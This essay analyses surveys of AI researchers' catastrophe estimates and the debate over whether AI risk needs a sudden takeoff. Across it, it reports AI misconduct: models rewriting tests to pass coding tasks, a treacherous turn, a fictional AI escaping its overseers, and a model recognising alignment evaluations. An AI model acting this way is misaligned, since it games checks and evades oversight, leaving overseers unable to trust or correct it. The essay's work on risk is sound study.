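Since 2011, several interviewers have asked AI researchers when human-level AI will arrive, how fast it will improve after that, and how likely it is to end in catastrophe. The answers that best test the common explanation come from people who think a fast takeoff is very unlikely. In the formula c = g + p·(h − g), c is almost equal to g, the risk from a gradual takeoff, when p is close to zero. If someone gives a fast takeoff a 1% chance and catastrophe a 0.1% chance, their g must be about 0.1% or less, however deadly they think a fast takeoff would be. If they instead put catastrophe at 40%, their g must be at least 39%.

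### Alexander Kruel's interviews

Alexander Kruel, who posted on the discussion site LessWrong as XiXiDu, began emailing experts in 2011 to find out what academics thought about risks from AI. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, lists the interviews and dates them from 2011 to 2013. Kruel changed his wording as he went along, but three of his questions stayed much the same:

1. By what year is there a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, if no global catastrophe halts progress?
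2. How likely is such an AI to modify itself until it is vastly superhuman within hours, within days, or within five years?
3. How likely is human extinction, given that people build an AI that can modify itself and that nobody has proved safe?

The third question was about a conditional risk and at first had no deadline. Kevin Korb, a computer scientist at Monash University, objected that the probability of human extinction "sometime or other is 1", and Kruel then added "within 100 years" to the question.

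*Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), a summary by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, covers 37 experts. Twenty gave a full set of dates, with medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070. Most seem to have found extinction implausible. Among the answers AI Impacts quotes, Brandon Rohrer put it below 1%, Tim Finin at 0.1% and Paul Cohen near zero, while Pat Hayes said zero and called the idea ludicrous. Michael Dyer, by contrast, thought it certain that people would lose their dominance, and that they would survive only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them.

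A median of 2035 was fairly early for 2012, yet as a group these experts had little fear. This comparison is loose because the people who gave dates and the people AI Impacts quotes on extinction are not all the same. Individuals who answered all three questions are more informative, though few of them answered entirely in numbers.

| Respondent | 10%, 50% and 90% dates | Rapid rise to vastly superhuman AI | Extinction |
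|---|---|---|---|
| Abram Demski | 2017, 2027, 2062 | Near zero within five years on fixed hardware; if it gets more computing power, 1% within hours, 5% within days, 90% within five years | About 0.1% |
| Shane Legg | 2018, 2028, 2050 | "Could be very fast, could be impossible" | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" within about a year of human-level AI |
| Kevin Korb | 2050, 2200, 2500 | Near zero if people copy a brain, otherwise hard to guess | No figure, but "every prospect" of AI that behaves reasonably |
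| Peter Gacs | 90% only: at least 80 years away | Rejected the scenario | About 1% |

Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Demski, then a doctoral student, expected human-level AI at almost the same time. The dates they expected therefore can't explain why Legg's lowest estimate of the chance of extinction is 50 times Demski's.

Demski showed his working, which makes his answer unusually easy to test. He described one route to extinction and multiplied five rough probabilities:

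- the AI has long-term goals of its own (10%)
- nobody has socialised it (10%)
- it finds a way to use spare computing power on the internet (90%)
- its goals are very bad for people (50%)
- it has no equally capable peers (10%)

The product is 0.045%, which Demski rounded up to 0.1% to allow for other routes. The last condition is close to the idea of one project pulling far ahead of the rest. If he had been certain of it, the product would have risen tenfold, to only 0.45%. His estimate was low mostly because of the kind of AI he expected people to build. He didn't fully trust the method. He noticed that he kept listing factors that could only make the risk smaller, and said he had given considerably higher figures in the past.

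The estimates from Rohrer, Finin and Hayes help to show how much risk they saw in a slower takeoff. Finin gave a 1% chance that human-level AI would become superhuman within five years and a 0.1% chance of extinction, so he must have thought a slower takeoff almost perfectly safe. Rohrer gave less than 1% for both, and Hayes gave zero for both. As the common explanation predicts, they didn't expect a fast takeoff and weren't worried. But they would also have given these answers if they thought alignment was easy at any speed, and none of the figures shows how they would have judged a takeoff lasting a day.

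Richard Loosemore, a lecturer at Wells College in New York, is the clearest counterexample to the idea that speed alone explains alarm. He gave arrival dates of 2015, 2020 and 2025, earlier than anyone else's in the table. He also thought it nearly certain that a human-level AI could quickly make itself vastly superhuman, unless its makers had used "dumb techniques". He called safety research before that point absolutely essential, but "not a difficult task at all". In his opinion, the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute found it hard only because they were devoted to methods that made it impossible. Loosemore agreed with Yudkowsky about speed but differed from him over alignment.

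Kruel used no fixed rule for choosing whom to interview. He wrote to well-known researchers, people his readers suggested and anyone he found by searching for certain keywords, and he also posted answers from people who asked to take part. The interviews show which combinations of beliefs people held, but they are not useful for estimating how common each combination was.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

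Müller and Bostrom surveyed more people in 2012 and 2013, inviting 549 and getting answers from 31% of them. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. The median estimate for superintelligence was 10% within two years of human-level AI and 75% within 30 years. In addition to the 18% for existential catastrophe, respondents gave an average of 13% to a long-run outcome that was bad on balance, for a combined chance of nearly one in three.

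The four groups differed a good deal. In this table the dates and takeoff figures are medians, and the figures for catastrophe are averages.

| Group | Response rate | 50% date | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 65% | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
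| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29% | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 8% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 10% | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 6% |

The group that expected AI soonest also expected the fastest takeoff and the worst outcome, so either belief might explain its pessimism. The general-intelligence researchers put the chance of superintelligence within two years 10 points higher than the most-cited authors did, and the chance of catastrophe 16 points higher. In the formula, raising p by 10 points can raise c by at most 10 points, even if a fast takeoff is always fatal and a gradual one perfectly safe. The difference in expected takeoff speed therefore seems too small to explain the whole difference in pessimism. This isn't conclusive, because it compares medians with averages, and the average chance of a two-year takeoff across all respondents was nearly twice the median.

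At the 30-year mark, the estimates of takeoff speed differ by 40 points. That gap could explain the extra 16 points of risk if h − g were 0.4, but "fast" would then have to include takeoffs lasting decades, which would give people plenty of time to respond.

Arrival dates explain the estimates no better than takeoff speed does. The two groups' median dates are ten years apart. For ten extra years of preparation to reduce the risk from 24% to 8%, each year would have to remove about 10% of the remaining risk, but McAleese's guess for the yearly reduction starts at about 2%.

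It is also possible that neither belief caused the other differences. The general-intelligence researchers had just attended meetings in Oxford that Müller and Bostrom hosted, one of them about the impacts and risks of AI. They also gave an extremely good outcome a higher probability than the most-cited authors did, 28% against 20%, so they may simply have expected AI to matter more. By contrast, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to answer, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. Their published tables compare only the groups, but they also put the raw, anonymous answers online, where a reader could check whether individuals who expected a faster takeoff gave higher estimates of risk.

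### High estimates from people who expected gradual progress

Christiano's estimate is more informative here than any in the early surveys, because he expected a gradual takeoff and was still very worried. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, lists his probability of "doom" as 46%. Suppose he gave a takeoff of minutes to days a 10% chance and thought it certain to end in catastrophe. That would account for 10 of the 46 points. The other 36 would have to come from the 90% of cases in which takeoff is slower, so his g would be 40%. Less pessimistic assumptions about a fast takeoff would make his g higher.

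This treats the 46% as a conditional risk of the kind of catastrophe MIRI had in mind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that people use "doom" for extinction, for permanent loss of control and for existential catastrophe in general, and its list doesn't separate these meanings. If part of Christiano's figure covers other ways of ruining the future, his g for an AI takeover is lower, though it would have to be far lower to match Finin's.

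Carlsmith's estimate falls between them. He put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, later raising it to more than 10%, without treating a sudden takeoff as essential to the argument. So among people whose worry did not rest on a fast takeoff, estimates run from almost nothing to nearly a half. That is about as wide as the range across the whole debate, so knowing that someone expects gradual progress gives little idea of how worried they are.

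Karnofsky and Amodei, who both doubted the early argument in 2011, appear on the same list at 50% and 10% to 25%, figures that overlap with Tallinn's "double digits". Neither gave a probability of catastrophe in the 2011 exchange, so how far their views moved is unknown. Much changed in between, including the arrival of AI systems that people could study and much nearer expected dates for human-level AI.

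### MIRI's estimates as the dates drew near

If dates mattered a lot to MIRI, its staff should have become more pessimistic as human-level AI came closer and the time to prepare ran out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yudkowsky at more than 95%. Soares, now MIRI's president, gave an estimate in 2021 that amounts to about 90%, setting aside the question of feasibility by 2070. There are no figures from 2008 or 2013 to compare these with.

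Large changes in outlook are also easy to miss when estimates are this close to 100%. A rise from 95% to 99% cuts the chance of survival from one in 20 to one in 100. Soares's remark that the odds would be much better after 2070 suggests that nearer dates did make his outlook worse.

Yudkowsky may never have felt that AI was safely far off. Demski recalled a phone call around 2009 in which Yudkowsky asked whether Demski would publish the correct logic for an AI if he found it. Demski said yes, and Yudkowsky decided that working with him was too risky. He told Demski that once someone had the right logic, it might take a year to build an AI able to improve itself to superhuman intelligence. This is only Demski's recollection, but it fits Yudkowsky's refusal to name a date. A median forecast of 2040 offers little reassurance to someone who thinks a single discovery could leave only a year.

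In a rough comparison, AI researchers in general seem to have moved their expected dates for human-level performance much closer while changing their estimates of the risk very little. According to *Expert Opinions*, an appendix to an online textbook on AI safety, the expected dates moved one to five decades closer after a 2022 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2% for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Müller and Bostrom's average had been 18% a decade earlier.

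But the two averages come from different populations. General-intelligence researchers supplied the largest share of Müller and Bostrom's replies and were the most pessimistic. The most-cited authors, who are more like the researchers surveyed in 2023, averaged only 8%, half the 2023 average. The surveys are therefore consistent with either no change in estimated risk or a doubling.

### Two groups that agreed about arrival

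The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, came closest to testing the rival explanations directly. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Half were "concerned" experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement. The other half were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that, at the end, the median concerned participant gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

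The sceptics and the concerned participants hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Dividing each group's risk estimate by its probability of arrival gives conditional risks of about 0.13% and 23%. The ratio between the groups stays at roughly 170 to one.

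Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics therefore expected at least three centuries to pass between AI outperforming people at nearly all mental work and AI being in charge. One sceptic said the risk would look substantially different in the 22nd century or later. He thought such AI would take longer to build, then more time to become misaligned, and a long time again to kill everyone.

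This is the best evidence in the record that speed matters, but it distinguishes decades from centuries, not days from years. A concerned participant could have answered 2045 whether they expected takeoff to last a week or ten years. The question also covers harmless cases, such as people choosing to leave most decisions to AI that serves them well.

The gap nearly closed when Rosenberg and colleagues asked instead for the chance of any of three outcomes over the next thousand years: AI causing extinction, misaligned AI halving the human population, or AI making people's lives miserable on average. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. So even people who expected change to take centuries thought there was a substantial risk of severe harm, though not necessarily of extinction. Including outcomes other than extinction probably closed some of the gap by itself.

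Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how particular events before 2030 would change people's minds, and the answers roughly show what the concerned group's estimates depended on. One event was a hundredfold drop, within a month, in the computing power needed for the best performance on a major benchmark. Both groups treated this as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself. Another was a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work.

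| Event by 2030 | Chance of it | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundredfold efficiency gain in a month | 16.5% | About 35% | 23% |
| Agreed solution to alignment in theory | 5% | 2% | About 26% |

The figures are medians for the concerned participants, who started at 25%. The two marked "about" are calculated as if all the medians in a row came from one person. On that assumption, the leap in efficiency makes a difference of 12 points and the alignment solution 24, so the group's estimates depended on both, but about twice as much on alignment. The sceptics also gave the alignment solution a 5% chance, and said it wouldn't change their estimates.

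Neither event is a perfect stand-in. Even without a jump before 2030, a fast takeoff could still come later. Experts chosen by the concerned group would decide whether the alignment problem had been solved, so part of the fall to 2% reflects trust in those experts. Still, these answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that the concerned participants were worried only because they expected a jump, since ruling one out before 2030 would have lowered their estimate by just two points.

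At least one participant took dates into account when estimating the risk. This participant, under the name Xander, started from 35% and added 10 points "for shorter timelines" if testers found by 2030 that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Preparation also affected some estimates. Six concerned participants lowered theirs during the project, and three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

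### Researchers in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, researchers could discuss an intelligence explosion as something their own employers were working towards. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Nearly all were willing to treat an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of this automation, though they differed widely over when it would happen and how fast. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

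Nine of the 25 participants were academics, and only five of the 25 did not name automation among the worst risks. At least four academics therefore did name it, so the concern extended to the more sceptical group. But Field and colleagues did not report how likely each person thought catastrophe was, and participants most often worried about concentrated power and rapid progress out of public view. Someone can fear that a company will gain too much power without expecting an AI to escape its makers' control. The sample is also narrow, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

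Other recent figures are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three:

- Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% and mentioned no deadline.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

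Anyone who puts 70% on extinction within three years must expect dangerous AI to arrive very soon and disaster to follow quickly. A reader can't tell from the number which belief matters more. The same is true of the estimate from Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*. In September 2025 he told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that he gave roughly 25% to 30% odds to the good future he hoped for, with perhaps a few years left to solve alignment.

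### Who answered, and what they counted as catastrophe

Who takes part in a survey can change its estimates by more than takeoff speed might explain. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median of around 50% on nearly the same question that AI researchers had answered in 2023 with a median of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of this gap to who chose to attend, along with small changes in the question and two years of progress in AI. Kruel's volunteers, the Oxford conference-goers and the experts whom Open Philanthropy recommended were all self-selected or hand-picked.

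Estimates can differ severalfold depending on how catastrophe is defined. In a comment on a summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's study (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. Someone with his views who gave a 25% chance of an extremely bad outcome would have answered 5% to Kruel, who asked only about extinction. Müller and Bostrom asked about existential catastrophe, and Rosenberg and colleagues also counted a collapse that kept the population below a million for a million years.

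People also tend to adopt related beliefs together. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about basic AI safety ideas were also the least worried. Learning the arguments may persuade people, or perhaps only people who are already worried bother to learn them. Either way, someone who read Bostrom or Yudkowsky would have met fast takeoff, hard alignment and the single attempt as parts of one argument. If many readers accepted the whole argument at once, belief in a fast takeoff would correlate with high estimates in any survey, even if those readers would have been just as worried without that belief.

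People who accepted one part and rejected another avoid this problem. Loosemore accepted a fast takeoff but thought alignment would be easy, and he was not alarmed by the task. Christiano rejected a fast takeoff but took misalignment seriously, and his estimate was close to one half. Legg and Demski agreed on arrival dates, and the two groups of forecasters agreed about arrival by 2100, but the estimates within each pair were far apart. People who expected AI to take centuries to gain control did give low estimates for this century. Among those who expected it to happen within decades, how hard they thought alignment would be predicts their estimates better than whether they expected takeoff to last days or years.

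## Whether the argument for catastrophe survives gradual progress

Christiano's estimate shows that someone can expect gradual progress and still be very worried, but not whether the case for catastrophe holds up without a sudden jump in capability. Tom Adamczewski took up that question while working at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, concluded that *Superintelligence* relies on a discontinuity for three of its main steps:

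- One AI gets far enough ahead of all the others to take control of the world.
- People cannot solve alignment by trial and error.
- A badly motivated AI behaves well until nobody can stop it, in a treacherous turn.

Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is likely depends on these steps, so on this reading it also depends on the jump in capabilities. A reader who summarised Adamczewski's essay in a comment wrote that if capabilities rose gradually, people would presumably see weaker AIs try to deceive them about bad goals and fail.

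Two parts of Bostrom's argument don't depend on a sudden jump in capability. He thought a project with a six-month lead could win a decisive advantage in a takeoff lasting a year, and his story of the treacherous turn begins with decades of steady improvement. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes speed from suddenness, and counts progress as discontinuous only if capability, or its rate of growth, leaps to a new level. Guns improved far faster during the Industrial Revolution than before it, but progress from one kind to the next still looked roughly continuous. AI could likewise go from human level to superintelligence within a year while passing through every stage in between.

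A jump makes all three steps more likely. Someone who stops expecting a jump can still think catastrophe is possible, but has to work out how much less likely it is without one.

### Danger without a jump

Christiano and Grace had already begun to argue that misaligned AI could be dangerous without a discontinuity. As Adamczewski summarises them, people may use advanced AIs throughout the economy before solving alignment, and human values will then slowly lose influence over what happens, even if no AI seizes power. For example, a health service might reward an AI for shortening waiting lists, and the AI might do so by making the lists harder to join. People can notice and correct one such case, but they may not be able to once AIs run most of the economy, each optimising for something measurable that differs slightly from what people want.

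An AI has to be far ahead of the next-best AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. But as the reader who summarised Adamczewski's essay pointed out, AIs in general only have to be far ahead of people for human values to lose out in this way. That could happen as easily after a takeoff of thirty years as after one of a week.

But this argument is a weaker one for catastrophe in MIRI's sense. Adamczewski thought Christiano and Grace seemed undecided about whether such an outcome would be existential, and he found the newer arguments less detailed than Bostrom's. It is also unclear why people wouldn't fix the problem while AIs were still weak. The same reader answered that an early fault might be obvious but hard to fix, and that people would keep using an AI that was "aligned enough" to be helpful. The reader still expected people to cope, mostly from a general faith in humanity's ability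 to deal with problems.

Another commenter described a gradual route to outright catastrophe. AI accidents get worse over years or decades, but alignment is very hard and nobody gets it right. The accidents become a political issue, and some countries ban the research while others speed it up on the theory that smarter systems will help with alignment. The accidents continue until one kills everyone. The commenter was confident that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough to avoid this, but less sure the faster the takeoff. Yudkowsky had said in 2013 that a series of gradually larger disasters would make him much more optimistic, but in this scenario the disasters happen and people still can't agree on what to do about them.

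Christiano also thought that gradual progress could end in a sudden coup by AIs. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he wrote that if very powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm, people would have very little chance of keeping control of their future. But he thought Yudkowsky imagined such an AI appearing in a world much like the present one. Christiano expected that before any AI could defeat humanity with tiny self-copying machines, other AIs would already have killed people in "more boring ways" or transformed human research. He expected training to weed out any AI that hid its abilities, because developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things. He also thought that AIs able to double the pace of AI research could probably greatly speed up alignment research.

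Gradual progress doesn't remove the danger, as Christiano acknowledged. If people can't solve alignment, AIs with similar abilities may not be able to either. But gradual progress does change the resources people would have when they first run an AI that could overpower them.

### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the least hedged version of the argument so far. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Collier objected that such near-certainty requires a radical discontinuity, and that continuous progress would not justify it even if the progress were fairly fast.

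Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, disagreed. In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials of the book's title), Harms (2025) went through the book's main claims and found that hardly any needed an intelligence explosion. For example, the book's claims that developers don't understand the minds they are training and that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power hold whatever the speed of progress, on this view. The AI in the book's long fictional scenario can't improve itself much until after it has defeated humanity, and Harms wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares chose this deliberately to show that the argument works without an explosion.

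Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid spotted so late that there is time for only one mission to deflect it. Engineers already know a lot about spacecraft, all of it relevant, but they still get only one try because a failure would be global and irreversible. Harms accepted that a long period with weaker AIs would help, much as players of a computer game build up their skills on easy enemies. But those fights don't let the players practice against the final enemy. Similarly, people may learn something from an AI that tries to take over the world and fails, but they will still have no experience with one strong enough to succeed.

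Harms also argued that Yudkowsky considers work on present AI insufficient for dealing with superintelligence, although he is commonly said to consider it irrelevant. People can spend years on a problem that is too hard for them, learn a great deal and still be nowhere near a solution.

Replying in the comments, Collier agreed that she had been careless in treating an intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff and a discontinuity as much the same thing. She still thought the book's argument needed the first dangerous AI to be radically different from earlier ones, because otherwise lessons from the earlier ones would help. She thought there was a strong argument that people *might* be fine because of gradual progress, but said she would have agreed with a book that claimed only an unacceptably high chance of death. She wrote that the case was "maybe plausible" without a discontinuity, but that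 she couldn't see the argument that it was certain.

Harms liked that line and agreed that the book doesn't prove that people will certainly die if they build a superintelligence. By the end of the exchange, neither of them thought that gradual progress made catastrophe impossible or that the book had shown it to be inevitable. They still disagreed about how likely catastrophe was and whether there would be a single test.

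Collier doubted that there is some level of intelligence at which an AI becomes able to take over the world, because that ability also depends on its opponents and on tasks that intelligence alone may not speed up much. Biologists had told her that the kind of bioengineering in MIRI's scenarios would take many rounds of slow experiments. She expected a wide range of abilities at which AIs would outdo human experts but couldn't overthrow humanity on their own, and she thought the outcome in that range would depend a lot on how people responded.

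One commenter denied that anyone would ever build a single AI that seized the world. If people used genetic engineering to make each generation a little more capable, the enhanced people would gradually take over companies and governments, without anyone ever creating a single superhuman who seized power. The commenter expected AIs to gain control just as gradually, while people corrected their faults. Christiano and Grace worried about a similar future, but the commenter found it reassuring. Whether it is reassuring depends on whether people can still correct AIs once AIs hold most of the power. Another commenter warned that people could pass the point of no return long before an AI took over, for example because too much of the economy had come to depend on it.

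### Whether the book's own story contains a jump

In the book's scenario, a company called Galvanic has its new AI, Sable, think for sixteen hours overnight, using a method that lets it do far more thinking in parallel. Sable works out that it can change itself to become more capable, starts thinking in a way its overseers can't read, and plans its escape. Collier took this as evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument needed a discontinuity after all.

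One commenter replied that Sable had the same general abilities as earlier AIs, only more of them. Collier answered that, if so, she didn't see why studying those AIs wouldn't have helped contain it. Another commenter argued that she had overstated how new Sable's behaviour was. In this commenter's view, earlier versions had also thought about avoiding retraining but weren't clever enough to succeed, and Sable's engineers had built in several advances at once, as real companies do between model generations. Collier maintained that no earlier AI in the book could deliberately make itself more capable during training.

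Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, raised a more practical objection in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). He thought a real company would increase the amount of parallel thinking in stages, if only for engineering reasons. He didn't think this would have saved a company as incautious as he expected real ones to be. His point weakens the story as a forecast, but it suggests that carelessness might be enough to make the story end badly, even without a jump.

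### What people could do with the time

Shlegeris set out two ways to get from "a superintelligence built today would kill everyone" to "a superintelligence will kill everyone". One is to claim that the world will look much the same when superintelligence arrives, for example because weaker AIs will have had little effect. The other is to accept that the world may look very different, with decades more research and powerful AI already in wide use, but claim that none of this will change the outcome. Shlegeris thought Yudkowsky and Soares relied on this second claim. He rejected it and complained that they say almost nothing in its defence in their book.

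The philosopher Will MacAskill made a similar complaint in a review quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a post that collects such objections ("FOOM" is slang for an intelligence explosion). He expected AI to go from automating its own research to true superintelligence in months or years, without any great leap. In his picture, people would align an AI slightly below human level, use it to help align one at human level, and then use both to help align the next, so they would never have to align a superintelligence by themselves.

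Splitting the task up in this way lowers the risk only if each step is much safer than the whole. Suppose a single leap would have a 50% chance of failing. If people replace it with ten steps that each have a 5% chance of failing, and any failure is fatal, the total risk is still about 40%. If each step has a 1% chance, the total is about 10%. People can also survive failures in the early steps, which lowers the total further. But using a chain of steps adds another risk, because an AI with undetected bad goals will help align its successor.

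MacAskill thought Yudkowsky had missed Christiano's distinction between having only one critical try and being unable to learn before it. Shlegeris, who described the issue in almost the same terms, took Yudkowsky to be saying that even gradual progress would bring huge problems, because of a "phase change" between AIs that can't take over and AIs that can. He said that judging this claim requires imagining progress that really is gradual and asking whether the problems would have shown up in weaker AIs if people had looked harder. He found that his opponents kept returning to the argument that progress wouldn't be gradual.

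The phase change doesn't require a jump in ability. Suppose an AI with bad goals will act on them only if it has at least a 90% chance of success. Its chance could rise by one point a year for decades, and its behaviour would still change completely in the year it reached 90%. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, thought the book never made clear why there should be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AI that could end the world. A patient AI with an accurate view of its own chances would create that break. AIs that were less patient or misjudged their chances would give people warnings.

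Critics also disagreed with MIRI about whether alignment has to be perfect. One commenter on the FOOM post argued that nobody ever "solves" car safety. Engineers make cars a little safer each year, and that is enough. Another replied with a case where partial success wasn't enough, the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 because rubber seals in a booster got too cold to hold back hot gas. But engineers had seen damaged seals after earlier flights and had warned against launching in the cold, and their managers went ahead anyway. The example shows that a sudden disaster can follow useful warnings, which is closer to Christiano's worry about institutions than to the claim that nobody can learn in advance.

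If progress is gradual, the first AI able to take over will be barely able to do so. Shlegeris thought Yudkowsky and Soares reasoned too much about arbitrarily intelligent AIs, and that their arguments were much stronger for those than for an AI barely above human level. But he noted that a weaker AI might have to kill people to take over, while a far stronger one could simply push them aside.

### How much work is enough

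MacAskill answered Harms's point about insufficiency in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay by MIRI's Rob Bensinger. He asked how anyone could be so confident that everything people do will not be enough, including work done with the help of human-level AIs and in the extra time gained by keeping those AIs under control.

Suppose nobody knows how much research alignment needs, and someone thinks it equally likely to be 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 researcher-years. If people will have done 5,000 by the first critical try, there is a 50% chance that they will have done enough. To be 95% sure that they will fail, this person would have to be 95% sure that alignment needs more than 5,000. But if it does need 10,000, everyone still dies even if people double the work from 2,000 to 4,000. A lot of real learning could therefore leave the risk almost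 unchanged if the total still falls short, but anyone nearly certain of doom must also be confident about the size of a task that nobody has ever completed.

MIRI's side has some evidence that the task is large. One commenter on Shlegeris's review accepted the book's comparison of current alignment research to alchemy, a craft with many recipes and no underlying theory. They described the hope that AI assistants will solve the problem as a plan to go, in about three years, from alchemy to a Moon landing that works the first time, and on reflection called it "only moderately crazy".

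### Whether lessons from weaker models carry over

Developers have often corrected bad behaviour in their models after release. In 2023 "Sydney", the personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, tried to break up a journalist's marriage and turned hostile when it failed. By 2025, as Collier pointed out, such open hostility was extremely rare in ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users. This is evidence that people can release an imperfect AI, see how it fails and fix it.

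Other faults were harder to remove. Several leading models of 2025 cheated on programming tasks, for instance by rewriting the tests meant to check their work. A commenter on Harms's reply noted that the companies knew about this before release but couldn't fix it in time, and sold the models anyway, which did their customers some harm. The problem later became less common. Collier thought the companies could have fixed it had they made it a priority. If she was right, the cheating shows more about commercial pressure than about how hard alignment is, though either could lead to customers' deaths.

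These examples all concern AIs that could not have taken over the world. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the institute's current views, argues that many of the difficulties in aligning a superintelligence don't appear at levels of ability where failure is harmless. MIRI compares testing an AI at those levels to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse great power.

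In October 2026 the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that the assessment would have detected a higher risk.

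If METR is right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that alignment methods work, because an AI too weak to cause one would not have done so whether its goals were good or bad. METR did not find that the models had bad goals or that present methods would fail on stronger models, and its judgement covered only one company's models at one time. But that judgement does weaken the most natural argument for optimism, that the next generation will be safe because every generation so far has been.

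In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* described tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Tests like these can therefore show very little about how it behaves when it doesn't consider that it might be in a test, much as in MIRI's board game.

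The model can consider that it is being tested without believing it, though, and the figure doesn't show that it would behave worse if it thought nobody was testing it. Much depends on how often it has the same thought in ordinary use. If it does so in 5% of real conversations, it can tell tests from real work fairly well, and good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. If the rate is 90%, it can hardly tell them apart, and an AI that behaves well whenever it might be under test would behave well nearly all the time, but only until it met an opportunity too large for anyone to have staged as a test.

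Lessons from weaker models also help only if people act on them, and Kraus doubted the book's account of how people would behave. In the book, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, on the day it finishes training, yet the company does no real safety testing. Kraus found this implausible for a world with AI that strong. He thought earlier visible disruption, such as job losses or scams using faked video, could alarm the public and push governments to act.

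### The dispute as one about the size of g

In the earlier notation, Collier, MacAskill and Shlegeris disagree with MIRI about g, the risk of catastrophe if takeoff is gradual. They could all accept that a week-long takeoff would probably be fatal. Harms and MIRI hold that g is nearly as high as h, while the critics hold that it is much lower.

The earlier formula was g = d × q × (1 − s), where d is the chance that a first critical try of any kind happens, q is the chance of failure on that try without useful practice, and s is the share of that risk that practice removes. The table sets q at 95%, a very pessimistic assumption, and shows how large s would have to be to produce three different values of g.

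| Risk if takeoff is gradual (g) | Share removed by practice (s), if a critical try is certain | The same, if its chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | Impossible |
| 40% | 58% | 16% |
| 10% | 89% | 79% |

MIRI's research leadership put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. For g to be that high, a critical try must be almost inevitable and practice must remove almost none of the risk. Modest doubt about either lowers g considerably. For example, if d is 80% and s is 30%, g is 53%.

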